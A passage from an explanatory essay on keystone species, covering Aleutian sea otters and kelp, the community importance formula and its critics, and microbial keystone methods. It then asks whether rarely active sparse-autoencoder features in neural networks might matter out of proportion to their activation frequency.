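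$$40{,}728 \times 0.412 \times 0.0003 \approx 5 .$$

The crews saw six. The whales could therefore have been the cause without more people noticing, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because with so few events, six sightings would have been unsurprising if the true expected number were anywhere from about three to eleven. The calculation also assumes that an observer would notice every kill within range.

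At the peak of the decline, killer whales would have had to kill about 10,000 otters a year across the archipelago to account for the losses. Estes and colleagues calculated from a killer whale's energy needs that only six whales, each eating four or five otters a day and nothing else, could have done this.

Why killer whales would start eating otters is much less certain. Estes and colleagues proposed that industrial whaling after the Second World War removed the large whales that killer whales had eaten, so they turned to seals and sea lions, and finally to otters. They called this account speculative. Other researchers disputed it, and Estes's *Selected Publications* include two defences of it, from 2008 and 2009, as well as a 1999 reply to critics of the killer whale explanation itself.

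The otter effect does not depend on how that argument ends. Killer whales do not graze kelp, so if they changed the reef mainly by eating otters, their arrival was close to the removal experiment that nobody could carry out. There was no untouched control, because otters declined across the whole archipelago, and some unnoticed change in the ocean could have helped the urchins. But that change would have had to begin just as the otters disappeared, and it would not explain the opposite change at sites where otters had returned. The otters did not recover quickly. *Sea otter population collapse in southwest Alaska (2021)* dates the decline from about 1990 to the 2015 surveys.

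### Where kelp survived with few otters or none

The evidence from the Aleutians is good, but it does not show that every kelp forest needs otters. Foster and Schiel, who studied the kelp forests of California, pointed out that kelp there often persists without them. If so, losing otters is not enough on its own to turn a forest into a barren. Urchins must also be able to multiply, and in some places few young urchins settle or other predators eat them. Otters may still reduce urchins where urchins are abundant, but the Californian forests are strong evidence against treating the Aleutian result as a rule for the whole Pacific coast.

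The random survey by Estes and Duggins answers the criticism only for Alaska. It removed the suspicion that the pattern came from a few striking islands, but it included no sites in California.

Kelp forests in Australia and New Zealand have no predator with an influence like the otter's. Estes and colleagues suggest that seaweeds there evolved under heavy grazing and developed chemical defences. Brown seaweeds there contain about ten times as much of the main defensive compounds as those of the North Pacific, although the local grazers also tolerate these compounds better. In this account, otters protected North Pacific kelp from grazing for so long that it never needed strong defences, so it suffers badly when otters disappear. The researchers acknowledge that many other differences between the two regions could confound the comparison.

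The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill provided a test within Alaska by killing many otters around northern Knight Island, in Prince William Sound. In *Changes in sea urchins and kelp following a reduction in sea otter density*, Dean, Bodkin and colleagues (2000) estimated that the area lost 165 otters, which either died or were taken away for treatment. Only 77 lived there in 1993, so the population had fallen by at least 53%, and it stayed low through 1998. The researchers compared urchins there with urchins at Montague Island, which the oil had largely missed and where otters were about ten times as dense.

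Urchins were scarce at both islands, with fewer than 0.06 per square metre on the standard survey lines, although a larger share of those at Knight Island were over 20 mm across. Kelp at six sites around Knight Island covered 63% of the seabed in 1990, 66% in 1993 and 53% in 1998, but these differences were not statistically significant. In more than a thousand dives, the team saw only two dense patches of urchins below the tide line, and only one had a barren around it. Both patches were gone three years later.

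Dean and colleagues offered several explanations, including that the loss of otters may have been too small. An invented example shows how half the otters might control urchins almost as well as all of them. Suppose the urchins on a reef add 100 kg of growth a year, and ten otters could eat 300 kg if they found that many. If five otters died, the other five could still eat 150 kg, enough to hold the urchins down. If nine died, the last one could eat only 30 kg, so urchins would accumulate at 70 kg a year until they ran short of kelp.

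Or perhaps few young urchins settle in the Sound, so urchins could not multiply quickly even with fewer otters. Comparing the Sound with the Aleutians does not easily separate these two explanations, because the Aleutians had both a larger loss of otters and a larger supply of small urchins. But a scarcity of young urchins does not protect kelp indefinitely. Few young urchins seem to settle near Sitka, in southeast Alaska, yet Estes and Duggins found dense populations of large ones there where otters were few. In Prince William Sound itself, divers in 1984 found more than 1,000 urchins per square metre in parts of Shotgun Cove, before otters returned there. So the Sound can produce many urchins if otters are absent for long enough, and nine years with a third or half of the otters still in place may have been too short a test.

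Other explanations remain possible. Sunflower stars and gulls also eat urchins, and both were common in the Sound. Dean and colleagues could not rule out that the oil had limited the urchins, because their earlier survey could have detected only a large effect.

Otters do not always prevent an outbreak of urchins, either, as the 2014 surge at Monterey showed.

### Natural comparisons and controlled removal

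Dayton's work at Amchitka checked natural evidence against experiment on a small scale. He could not manipulate otters or urchins, so he cut away one kind of kelp at a time in shallow water and left neighbouring plots uncut for comparison. The tallest kelp, *Alaria*, forms a thick canopy at the surface and looks like the dominant plant. When Dayton removed it from a plot where it covered 75% of the area, the seaweeds below had not changed significantly by the next spring. When he removed the shorter *Laminaria*, the cover of *Alaria* rose from 5% to 100%. *Alaria*, the most conspicuous kelp, therefore had little effect on its neighbours and grew only where they left room.

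During the winter, storms rolled two boulders through one of Dayton's control plots and destroyed most of its *Laminaria*. *Alaria* cover there rose from 45% to 100%, which agreed with the results of his removals with pruning shears. He could be fairly sure of the cause because he had recorded the plot beforehand and another control plot nearby did not change.

The evidence on otters has some of the advantages of a controlled removal, on a larger scale than any experimenter could manage. Differences between islands could explain the 1974 comparison, but not what happened when otters returned to the same sites. A slow change in the ocean might explain an increase in kelp, but it would have to reverse to explain the decline in the 1990s. These comparisons have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Studies of otter diets also support the link between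 otters and urchins, and grazing experiments support the link between urchins and kelp. For Alaska, the case that otters strongly affect kelp is about as firm as the case that starfish limit mussels.

A single figure for how strongly they do so would mislead. Dean and colleagues also cite work by the ecologist Brenda Konar in the Semichi Islands, at the western end of the Aleutians, where a loss of about half the otters had little visible effect.

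| Place | Change in otters | Urchins | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Alaska | Returned | Biomass fell by nearly 100% | Rose abruptly |
| Aleutians, recolonised sites | Returned | Biomass fell by 50% | Rose slowly and less |
| Western Aleutians, 1990s | Fell by about 90% | Biomass rose ninefold | Fell by nearly 90% |
| Northern Knight Island | Fell by at least 53% | Stayed scarce | No significant change |
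| Semichi Islands | Fell by about 50% | No apparent change | Little or no change |

Judging from the western Aleutians, one would have expected the kelp around Knight Island to thin out after the spill, but it did not. Someone who had studied only Knight Island might have concluded that otters hardly matter to kelp, which would have been badly wrong about Adak.

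## How ecologists measure an effect out of proportion to abundance

Starfish at Mukkaw Bay and otters in the western Aleutians both had large effects. To call them keystone species, an ecologist also has to show that the effects were larger than the animals' abundance would suggest. Neither Paine's counts nor the divers' surveys are enough on their own to show this. It requires a number for the effect, a number for the abundance, and a rule for comparing them.

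### The community importance formula

Power and colleagues proposed such a rule in 1996. For a species that researchers have removed completely, community importance (CI) is

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{t_N - t_D}{t_N} \times \frac{1}{p}$$

The variable $t$ is any quantitative trait of the community, such as the number of species, the yearly growth of plants or the amount of seaweed. Its value is $t_N$ in the intact community and $t_D$ after the removal. The variable $p$ is the species' proportional abundance before the removal, usually its biomass divided by the combined biomass of all the other species.

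The first fraction is the total effect, the proportion by which the trait changes. Dividing by $p$ relates that effect to the species' abundance. Suppose a plant makes up 1% of a meadow's biomass, the trait is total biomass, and nothing else responds when researchers remove the plant. Total biomass falls by 1%, so CI is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, and the effect is in proportion to the plant's abundance. If a trait rises by 1% instead, CI is −1. A keystone species has a CI far above 1 or far below −1.

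At Mukkaw Bay the count fell from fifteen species to eight, so the total effect was (15 − 8) / 15 = 0.47. Paine did not weigh the community, so nobody knows $p$. CI would be about 47 if the starfish made up 1% of the biomass, and about 9 if they made up 5%.

The choice of trait matters more than the guess at $p$. When Lafferty and Suchanek included the animals that live among mussels, they estimated about 45 species with starfish and 300 without. The total effect is (45 − 300) / 45 = −5.67, and with the same assumed $p$ of 0.01, CI is about −567. Piraino, Fanelli and Boero (2002), in *Variability of species' roles in marine communities*, remark that if ecologists had first thought of mussels as a habitat, they would have regarded the starfish as a disturbance that prevents a rich community from developing.

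Part of the gap between 47 and −567 arises because a trait can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. If a removal had instead reduced 300 species to 45, the same two counts would give a total effect of 0.85 and a CI of 85. Scores for species that raise a trait are therefore not on the same scale as scores for species that lower it.

Counting the removed species can also give a high CI to a species that has no effect on the others. If researchers remove one species from a community of fifteen, the count falls by at least one, or 6.7%. For a species with a $p$ of 0.001, that drop alone gives a CI of 67. To avoid this, researchers have to leave the removed species out of the counts both before and after removal, as Paine did with the starfish.

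### Why a high score is not enough

The imagined virus that makes wildebeest sneeze shows why the formula needs a second condition. Suppose the virus makes up one hundred-millionth of the community's biomass, and the sneezing animals eat slightly less, so that the amount of grass changes by 0.01%. The magnitude of CI would be 0.0001 / 0.00000001 = 10,000, about two hundred times the starfish's 47, even though the change in grass is too small to notice.

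Power and colleagues therefore required the total effect, before division by $p$, to be large as well. It has to be big enough to detect amid the fluctuations of a natural system and to change profoundly how that system works. They did not set numerical thresholds for either condition, because they thought it was too early and that the right values might differ between traits.

Researchers also have to wait long enough for indirect effects to appear. Brown and Heske kept rodents, including kangaroo rats, out of desert plots for more than ten years before they saw strong effects on the vegetation. Their funding had ended by then, and they had continued out of interest.

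### Removing some of a species or all of it

Power and colleagues also gave a more general version of CI, for cases in which a species becomes slightly more or less abundant:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{d(\text{trait})}{dp} \times \frac{1}{\text{trait}}$$

One measure of a species' effect is the rate at which a community trait changes as the species' abundance changes, divided by the trait. It includes effects that pass through other species. If the trait changes in a straight line with abundance, this measure gives the same result as the removal formula. Otherwise the two can differ greatly.

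Losing a few sea otters affects kelp very differently from losing all of them. *Ecological Effectiveness* (Soulé, Estes and colleagues, 2003) reports that by 1993 otters in the Aleutians had fallen to about half the number the islands could support. Urchins had roughly doubled, but the kelp forest was apparently still standing, judging from divers' casual observations and measurements of grazing damage. The kelp collapsed only when otters fell to somewhere between a half and a tenth of their full density. An ecologist who measured the effect of losing a few otters from a full population would therefore have given otters a community importance (CI) near zero for kelp, while measuring complete removal would have given a very large one.

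Soulé and colleagues call the otter density at which the forest collapses the breakpoint, and they argue that conservation plans should aim to keep otters above it, not just prevent their extinction. The breakpoint differs by a factor of ten or more between places, and it depends on whether otters are increasing or declining, so a single CI for otters can't capture it. One reason it varies is that an established kelp forest resists urchins. The moving plants beat urchins back, and broken-off pieces feed them, so they stay put and wait for food. On bare rock, hungry urchins roam and eat young kelp as it settles.

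### Effect per individual

Paine used a different measure, interaction strength, which is the effect of one individual consumer on its prey. In his 1992 version it is

$$\text{interaction strength} = \frac{t_N - t_D}{t_D} \times \frac{1}{n}$$

where $t_N$ is the amount of prey with the consumer present, $t_D$ the amount without it, and $n$ the number of consumers. In an invented example, a patch of rock grows 100 young kelps with no grazers and 20 with four chitons. The interaction strength is (20 − 100) / 100 × 1/4 = −0.2, so on average each chiton removes a fifth of the kelp that would otherwise have grown.

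The choice between dividing by individuals and dividing by biomass matters when animals differ in size. A single otter has a far larger effect than a single urchin, partly because it weighs much more, and dividing by biomass corrects for that difference in weight. Piraino and colleagues point out that counting individuals is impractical for organisms such as sponges, so CI, which divides by biomass, is more usable on much of the seabed.

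The two measures also usually come from different experiments. Researchers typically measure interaction strength in small enclosures with only a few important species, where they can vary the number of consumers and little background variation remains. CI is meant for a whole community, including all its indirect effects. Power and colleagues expected the two measures to rise and fall together in most circumstances.

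Paine measured the effects of seven invertebrate grazers on young kelp over eight months. Most had effects close to zero, and a few had strong ones. William Fagan and Lawrence Hurd found a similar pattern when they studied how a praying mantis affected more than a dozen groups of insects and other arthropods in an old field over 21 days. Their experiment shows that one predator affects its prey unequally, whereas Paine's shows that consumers differ in their effect on the same prey.

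If most species have weak effects and a few have strong ones, a researcher who tests only some of them will probably miss the strong ones. Suppose one species in twenty has a strong effect. A researcher who removes five species at random has about a 77% chance of missing every strong one, and could easily conclude that the community has no keystone.

Weak effects have proved the most common across field experiments and mathematical models, but the studies do not all measure the same thing. *Interaction strengths in food webs* (Berlow, Neutel and colleagues, 2004) lists eleven meanings of "interaction strength". Some describe a single feeding link, such as how much a predator eats per day, while others describe how the whole community responds when a species changes in abundance.

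Berlow and colleagues warn that the amount of food flowing from a prey species to its predator often fails to predict how much the predator reduces that prey. One reason, according to Power and colleagues, is that a prey species may be rare in a predator's diet because the predator has already eaten nearly all of it. In that case, the prey may increase dramatically once the predator is gone.

### Keystone, dominant, foundation and rare species

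Because the definition has two conditions, a species can miss being a keystone in more than one way. These are invented values for a single trait:

| Species | Proportional abundance, $p$ | Total effect of removal | CI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest tree | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Dominant |
| Predator | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 | Keystone |
| Scarce orchid | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | Rare, with no effect |
| Mild virus | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | Effect too small to count |

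The tree has the largest total effect of the four, but that is expected given its abundance, so it is a dominant species and not a keystone.

The term "foundation species" describes the kind of effect a species has, providing habitat, rather than the size of that effect relative to abundance. Mussels and giant kelp are both foundation and dominant species. Paul Dayton used the term differently when he introduced it in 1972. He meant a species disproportionately important to maintaining the community, and his examples included an urchin and the sunflower star. Soulé and colleagues use it for abundant species that interact strongly with others, such as bison, krill and bees, because they think many important species are too abundant to qualify as keystones.

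A keystone species need not be rare, although some ecologists have built rarity into the definition. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker quote a textbook by Charles Krebs that describes keystones as relatively rare species whose removal causes a large shift in the community. Neither of the two classic examples is rare. Ochre starfish are common on the Pacific coast, and some stretches of Alaska have had thousands of otters, though both have low biomass compared with the mussels or kelp around them. Most rare species are probably not keystones, and a keystone that becomes rare may stop having its effect. In the western Aleutians in the 1990s, otters became too scarce to protect the kelp forests.

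Many ecologists think that abundant species have the most influence on an ecosystem. The British plant ecologist Philip Grime argued in 1998 that a plant species' influence on processes such as growth and nutrient cycling is roughly proportional to its share of the plant biomass, an idea he called the mass ratio hypothesis. Power and colleagues accepted much of this, and they open their paper by saying that the most abundant species play a major role in controlling many processes, since they supply most of the energy and the physical structure that shelters other species.

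The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different traits. Biomass should be a good guide to how much plant material a meadow produces in a year, since the plants with the most leaves capture the most light. But a predator with very little biomass can determine which species occupy a rock by eating the strongest competitor. Even for production, abundance is not always a reliable predictor. Where otters vanished, so did most of the kelp and presumably most of its production.

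### Objections to the concept

Mills and colleagues complained of vagueness in 1993, and the 1996 definition did not end such complaints. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker collected eleven published definitions of a keystone species and eight variants, including keystone guilds, keystone structures and "cultural keystone species". They preferred a definition with numerical thresholds, but doubted that anyone could produce one that field ecologists could test.

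The lack of a threshold is a weakness, though many useful scientific categories have unclear boundaries. A more serious problem is that ecologists often call a species a keystone without estimating its CI, and a threshold would not help in those cases. Piraino and colleagues thought in 2002 that few species had yet been shown to play a keystone role, and that many proposed cases lacked strong experimental evidence.

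Even when researchers do measure a species' effect, the requirement that the total effect be large may decide nearly every case. Most species have so little biomass that almost any detectable effect is disproportionate. With a $p$ of 0.001, a total effect of only 5% gives a CI of 50. In practice, then, a species qualifies if its total effect is large and it isn't obviously abundant. Most species probably have total effects too small to qualify, so Cottee-Jones and Whittaker go too far in concluding that most species could, not only top predators.

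Stuart Hurlbert went further in 1997 and argued for dropping disproportion altogether. He wanted ecologists to study functional importance, the total change that removing a species would cause in the others, regardless of that species' abundance. Soulé and colleagues cite him for the related point that separating keystones from non-keystones arbitrarily divides a continuous range of interaction strengths.

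This argument is strong when the question is which loss would do the most damage. Suppose that losing a tree with a $p$ of 0.6 would reduce the number of species by 90%, and losing a predator with a $p$ of 0.001 would reduce it by 20%. The tree's CI is 1.5 and the predator's is 200. A manager who could save only one and chose the higher CI would save the predator and lose most of the forest's species.

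Measuring disproportion helps ecologists find important species that they would overlook if they ranked species by abundance. They can suspect that trees matter in a forest without an experiment, but they would miss the predator. A high community importance (CI) combined with a large total effect identifies such a species. Reporting total effect and abundance separately lets readers see how large the effect is and calculate its ratio to abundance.

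Because the ratio divides by abundance, it magnifies sampling error most in the rarest species, which will tend to have the most extreme scores even if they have no effect. If a species with no effect makes up one ten-thousandth of the biomass, and sampling error alone makes a trait measure 100 in the intact plots and 95 in the removal plots, its CI is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500, more than ten times the figure for Paine's starfish. For a species that makes up half the biomass, the same error gives a CI of 0.1.

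Power and colleagues' second condition deals with this in principle, since a 5% change would not count as a large total effect. But researchers can apply it only if they know how much their plots vary without any removal, which requires several plots of each kind. An error in $p$ matters less. If the true value were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the score would fall from 500 to 250, which is still far above 1.

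Nicholas Gotelli and colleagues avoided the problem in 2011 by not dividing by abundance. They studied the crusts that lichens, mosses and microbes form on soil in central Spain, and compared natural samples that contained a given species with samples that did not. They shuffled the data to see how large a difference chance would produce. According to Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, strong interactions between species and unmeasured differences in the soil or climate still confounded the estimates. Comparing natural samples cannot show whether a species changed its surroundings or just lives where they suit it.

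### Predicting keystones from their traits

Removing every species in turn is impractical in most places, so ecologists want to know which ones to test first. Ochre starfish and otters both eat a great deal relative to how fast their prey grows, and both concentrate on a prey species that would otherwise take over or strip the habitat.

Those traits do not reliably identify keystones. Power and colleagues describe a 1994 survey in which Bruce Menge's group examined well-studied marine and freshwater cases. Predators that preferred the dominant prey occurred both in systems with a keystone predator and in systems without one. The group checked eleven other traits of predators, prey and habitats, and none consistently distinguished the two kinds of system.

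A comparison by Piraino and colleagues helps to explain the failure. Starfish act as keystones where many young prey arrive, whereas otters do so where few arrive.

A species' role can also depend on which others are present. On some South Pacific islands, fruit bats are the last animals able to carry large seeds, because people wiped out the birds that used to do it. Power and colleagues considered the bats keystones there, but thought they probably weren't on islands that still had the birds. They were pessimistic about writing a field guide to strong interactors, because it would need maps showing how each species' effect varies with disturbance, productivity and the abundance of its neighbours.

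Davic (2003) tried to make keystone species predictable by redefining them. He compared a species' effect with its share of the biomass in its functional group (the species that play a similar role) rather than in the whole community. This makes abundance easier to measure, but ecologists still have to determine the size of the effect.

### Predicting keystones from their position in a network

Ecologists also draw the community as a network and look for species in important positions. The simplest measure is degree, the number of other species a species is directly linked to. *Simulating Food Web Dynamics along a Gradient* describes the keystone index, which also counts indirect links. Going up the food chain, each predator of a species adds 1 divided by the number of prey that predator has, plus a share of the predator's own score. If a seaweed is eaten by a snail that eats nothing else,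 the snail adds 1 to the seaweed's score. If a crab eats the snail and one other animal, the crab adds another half, so the seaweed scores 1.5. A matching sum runs down the chain from predators to prey.

The index needs only a list of who eats whom, so it cannot distinguish strong feeding links from weak ones. At Mukkaw Bay, it would count the ochre starfish and a predatory snail equally for eating barnacles, although only the starfish opened much space by doing so. Berlow and colleagues describe the discovery of keystone predation as one of the first demonstrations that a list of links alone does not predict how populations will respond.

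Microbiologists rely heavily on networks because they cannot remove a single species of bacterium from a human gut. They usually do not know which species interact, so they link species whose abundances rise and fall together across samples. Two species may show this pattern simply because both grow well in acidic conditions.

The species with the most links need not be the keystones, even when researchers know the true network. Berry and Widder (2014), in *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks*, simulated communities and measured how many species disappeared when each member was absent. Stronger keystones affected more species indirectly, through other species, but did not have more direct interactions.

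Researchers still name keystones from network position alone. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* (2024) describes a common procedure in which researchers identify well-connected species, delete them from the network on a computer, and check whether the network holds together. This tests whether the network depends on those species, but not whether the community does. In *Microbial community variations in adult Hyalomma dromedarii ticks* (2025), researchers required keystones to have high relative abundance as well as a central position, which is nearly the opposite of the 1996 definition.

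Keystones may also be missing from the data before the analysis begins. *Plant Host-Associated Mechanisms for Microbial Selection* (2019) notes that the usual statistical methods filter out the least abundant microbes, and that finding an uncommon one with a large effect requires sequencing each sample much more deeply.

### Predicting removals with machine learning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, tried to predict the result of a removal directly. They trained a neural network on many samples from one habitat to predict each species' share of the community from a list of the species present. To simulate a removal, they deleted a species from a sample's list and used the network to predict the new shares.

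They then compare this prediction with the composition expected if the other species did not respond. Suppose species A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a sample. If C were removed and nothing else changed, A and B would make up 62.5% and 37.5%. If the network instead predicts 90% and 10%, the two compositions differ by 27.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues multiply this difference by $(1 - p)$ to get a score they call keystoneness. Here $p$ is 0.2, C's share of the sample, so the score is 0.275 × 0.8 = 0.22.

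Multiplying by $(1 - p)$ avoids the inflated scores that come from dividing by a tiny number, but it removes most of the comparison with abundance. Suppose removing a species with a 30% share causes a difference of 0.4, and removing one with a 1% share causes a difference of 0.2. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 0.28 and 0.198, so the abundant species ranks higher. Dividing by $p$ gives 1.3 and 20, which reverses the order. For any species below a few per cent, $(1 - p)$ is so close to 1 that the score is nearly the total effect, which is closer to what Hurlbert wanted.

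Wang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated communities, each started with 50 species drawn from a pool of 100. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores was about 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. Network position was a much worse predictor. In the same kind of simulation, the correlations of a species' true score with both its degree and how often it lay on the shortest path between two others ranged from about zero to −0.28.

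They also tested the method on laboratory data from communities assembled from eight species of soil bacteria. It identified the species with the highest score in 17 of 20 communities, compared with 8 for degree and 5 for the shortest-path measure. This test is more convincing because real bacteria may not follow the equations that generated the simulated data. But eight species is far fewer than the hundreds in a gut.

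The method also assumes that a given list of species always settles into the same community. This assumption fails in kelp forests, where the same species can persist as a forest or as an urchin barren depending on the site's history. It may be safer for bacteria in a flask.

Real communities may also contain fewer keystones than the simulations, because Wang and colleagues strengthened some interactions at random so that keystones would appear. In *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025) grew 16 species of marine bacteria together on each of eight food sources. For each food source they also grew 16 mixtures that each lacked one species, and after 14 days they used DNA sequencing to see which species had survived.

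Of the 128 omissions, 115 had no effect on which other species were present. Twelve changed whether one other species survived, and one changed whether two did. In nearly all of these changes, a species that had failed to survive in the full mixture survived once a competitor was left out. The researchers found no keystone species on any food source. A standard model with random interactions had predicted that the most influential omission in a typical community would affect between four and five other species.

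The model fit the data much better when the researchers let species differ in the population size each could reach alone. A species that grows poorly is then held back by nearly all its competitors, so losing one of them makes little difference to it.

The figure of 115 is less striking than it sounds, because many of the omitted species would not have survived anyway. On one sugar, raffinose, only five of the sixteen persisted in the full mixture, so leaving out any of the other eleven could have had little effect. The communities also contained only bacteria, with no predator comparable to a starfish. Another group, working with seven species from maize roots, found that leaving out one of them led to the loss of five others. Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that careful selection of those seven species may explain the difference.

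*Quorum-sensing microbial dark matter enables core functions in wastewater microbiomes* (2026) picked keystones by network position among 986 species, then used Wang and colleagues' deep-learning model to check them. Agreement between the two methods would be mildly reassuring, but both rely on the abundance patterns of the same species, and neither involves removing a species from the wastewater.

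## What abundance and importance mean for a network feature

The idea of a keystone species applies to a neural network only if the network's features have something like a species' effect and abundance. Researchers can measure a feature's effect by ablation, but it is much less clear what its abundance would be.

The argument from keystone species to network features has three premises and a conclusion:

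1. A component's effect on a system can be far larger than its abundance would suggest.
2. In a network, how often or how strongly a feature is active plays the part of abundance.
3. Researchers choose which features to study, and judge whole dictionaries, by measures of that kind.
4. So they will overlook some features that matter a great deal to what the model does.

Starfish removals and otter losses support the first premise for ecosystems. Networks contain no predators, so these cases are not evidence about them, only a reason to check whether the premise holds there too.

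### How researchers choose features

Published methods often use activity to select which features to interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on image models, drops features that are active on too few image patches, then ranks the rest by mean activation and keeps the top 200 for interpretation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks each feature by its mean activation on the 50 patches where it is strongest and keeps the top 100. A feature that is very strong on 60 patches and inactive on the other million might reach the aircraft list, but a minimum frequency could exclude it before ranking.

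In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for some concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and examined the five features that were most strongly active on the last token. They counted a feature as "dead" if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which was true of about 2% of features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest. Many of these dead features are probably useless products of training, but a working feature that is active on one token in a billion would also have a 99% chance of being counted as dead.

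Some SAEs favor strongly active features by design. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) kept 64 in one stage of training and 32 in the next. To measure "causal importance", they removed the one, two, four or eight most active features and recorded how far the output changed. This can show that strongly active features matter, but it can't show whether a weakly active feature matters more, because it never removes the weakly active ones.

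Researchers judge whole dictionaries in a similar way, by the share of the activity's variance that the SAE reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how misleading this measure can be. The paper's SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but a few unusually large values put about 99.89% of it along a single direction. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost perfectly and missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which is only about 0.04% of the total. A forest survey that weighed every tree but missed a third of the remaining biomass would get a similarly good score.

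Some researchers also treat activity as importance. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often features were active and their mean squared activation on 100,000 tokens. Both fell steeply from the most active features to the least, which the paper describes as a hierarchy of "feature importance". Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suggested that extremely rare features might be the vast majority, "although less important, since they're uncommon". Anthropic asked readers to treat this informal note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

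The habit is not universal. Delisle and Tan point out that researchers often rank features by ablation when tracing how a model reaches an output. The aircraft researchers chose eight features by eye for their ablation experiments, looking for variety as well as strength, though they also wanted features a person could interpret. Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) criticise methods that infer a feature's meaning from the text that activates it. They work from the network's weights instead and check the result by ablation. The premise about researchers' habits therefore holds best for finding and describing features and for scoring dictionaries, and less well for explaining a particular output.

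Gaps in these lists can matter in practice. Anthropic used SAE features as one of several tools for investigating model behaviour in its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Several measures of abundance

A species' biomass is the number of individuals multiplied by their average weight. The nearest counterpart for a feature is its mean activation over all tokens, which equals its activation frequency multiplied by its average magnitude when active. Frequency alone is more like a count of individuals, and magnitude alone is more like body size.

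Share of variance is another candidate. If a feature has strength $m$ on a share $p$ of tokens and is zero on the rest, its mean is $pm$ and its variance is $p(1-p)m^2$. In this invented example, each feature's direction has length 1 and does not overlap with the others:

| Feature | Frequency | Magnitude when active | Mean activation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
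| Common | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The constant feature ranks first and the rare one last by frequency and mean activation, while the order is reversed by variance. By magnitude, the rare feature ranks first and the common one last. The constant feature has no variance because its value never changes, but later layers may still depend on it. Ecologists have mostly settled on biomass as the measure of abundance when discussing keystones, but network researchers have not settled on a single measure.

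The simplest measure of abundance is the share of units. Each feature is one entry in the dictionary, so this measure can't distinguish single features, but it works for groups. In each of ten models, Delisle and Tan found a group of 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the dictionary, whose share of the total effect of ablating features one at a time was 2 to 66 times its share of the dictionary. This ratio is close to a community importance score, with the number of features as the abundance.

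Activity and effect can rank features differently on a single text, as in an example from Templeton and colleagues. The prompt described John, who says that he wants to be alone, and the model had to complete a sentence about how he feels. The researchers measured how much each feature favoured "sad" over "happy". The top two features by ablation or attribution score were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Several of the top features by average activation responded only to the marker at the start of the text. Without those, the feature for wanting to be alone still came first, but the second was a feature that responds to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", not the one for sadness. This was one prompt, and *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that broader measurements of whether frequency predicts a causal role differ even in sign between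 types of SAE.

Frequency also differs from an ecologist's proportional abundance because several features can be active on the same token. Species' shares of the total biomass add up to 1. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, up to 300 features were active on an average token, so the frequencies could add up to as much as 300. Dividing each frequency by their sum would turn them into shares without changing their ranking.

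### Average effect and effect per firing

Comparing a feature's effect with its frequency requires a unit for the effect. Researchers commonly measure the effect by how much the model's loss increases when the feature is ablated. The loss on each token is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. If ablation adds 1 nat, the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7. An increase of 0.001 nats is barely noticeable, lowering a probability of 50% to 49.95%. An increase of 5 nats divides the probability by about 148, so 74% becomes 0.5%.

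Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of $T$ tokens, and setting it to zero adds an average of $e$ nats on each of those tokens. For now, suppose also that its removal affects only the tokens on which it is active. The average increase over all the tokens is

$$\frac{pT \times e + (1-p)T \times 0}{T} = p \times e .$$

Dividing by $p$ gives $e$ again, the effect per firing, where a firing is one token on which the feature is active.

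In an invented example, feature A is active on 20% of tokens and each firing is worth 0.001 nats. Feature B is active on one token in 100,000 and each firing is worth 5 nats.

| Feature | Share of tokens, $p$ | Effect per firing, $e$ | Average effect, $p \times e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.001 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| B | 0.00001 | 5 nats | 0.00005 nats |

A has four times B's effect on average, while B has 5,000 times A's effect per firing.

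The community importance formula gives the same result as dividing by $p$. If the trait is the average loss $L$, it rises from $L$ to $L + pe$ when the feature is removed, so

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{L - (L + pe)}{L} \times \frac{1}{p} = -\frac{e}{L} .$$

Dividing a feature's average effect over all tokens by its frequency $p$ gives its average effect when active, because averaging over all tokens had multiplied that effect by $p$. When an ecologist divides a starfish's effect by its share of the biomass, the result combines two separate measurements. Saying that a feature's effect is out of proportion to its frequency therefore means only that the feature matters a lot when it is active. This is a weaker claim than the one Paine made about starfish, but it is still worth testing, because the most common features may not have the largest effect per firing.

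B would probably not be a keystone by the 1996 definition, because its total effect is too small. If the model's average loss is 3 nats, ablating B raises it by less than 0.002%, so B is more like the virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. A also fails the definition, because ablating it raises the loss by less than 0.01%. Delisle and Tan found a feature in GPT-2 whose removal raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 17%. That is an increase in average loss of about 0.16 nats, or 800 times the increase from ablating A.

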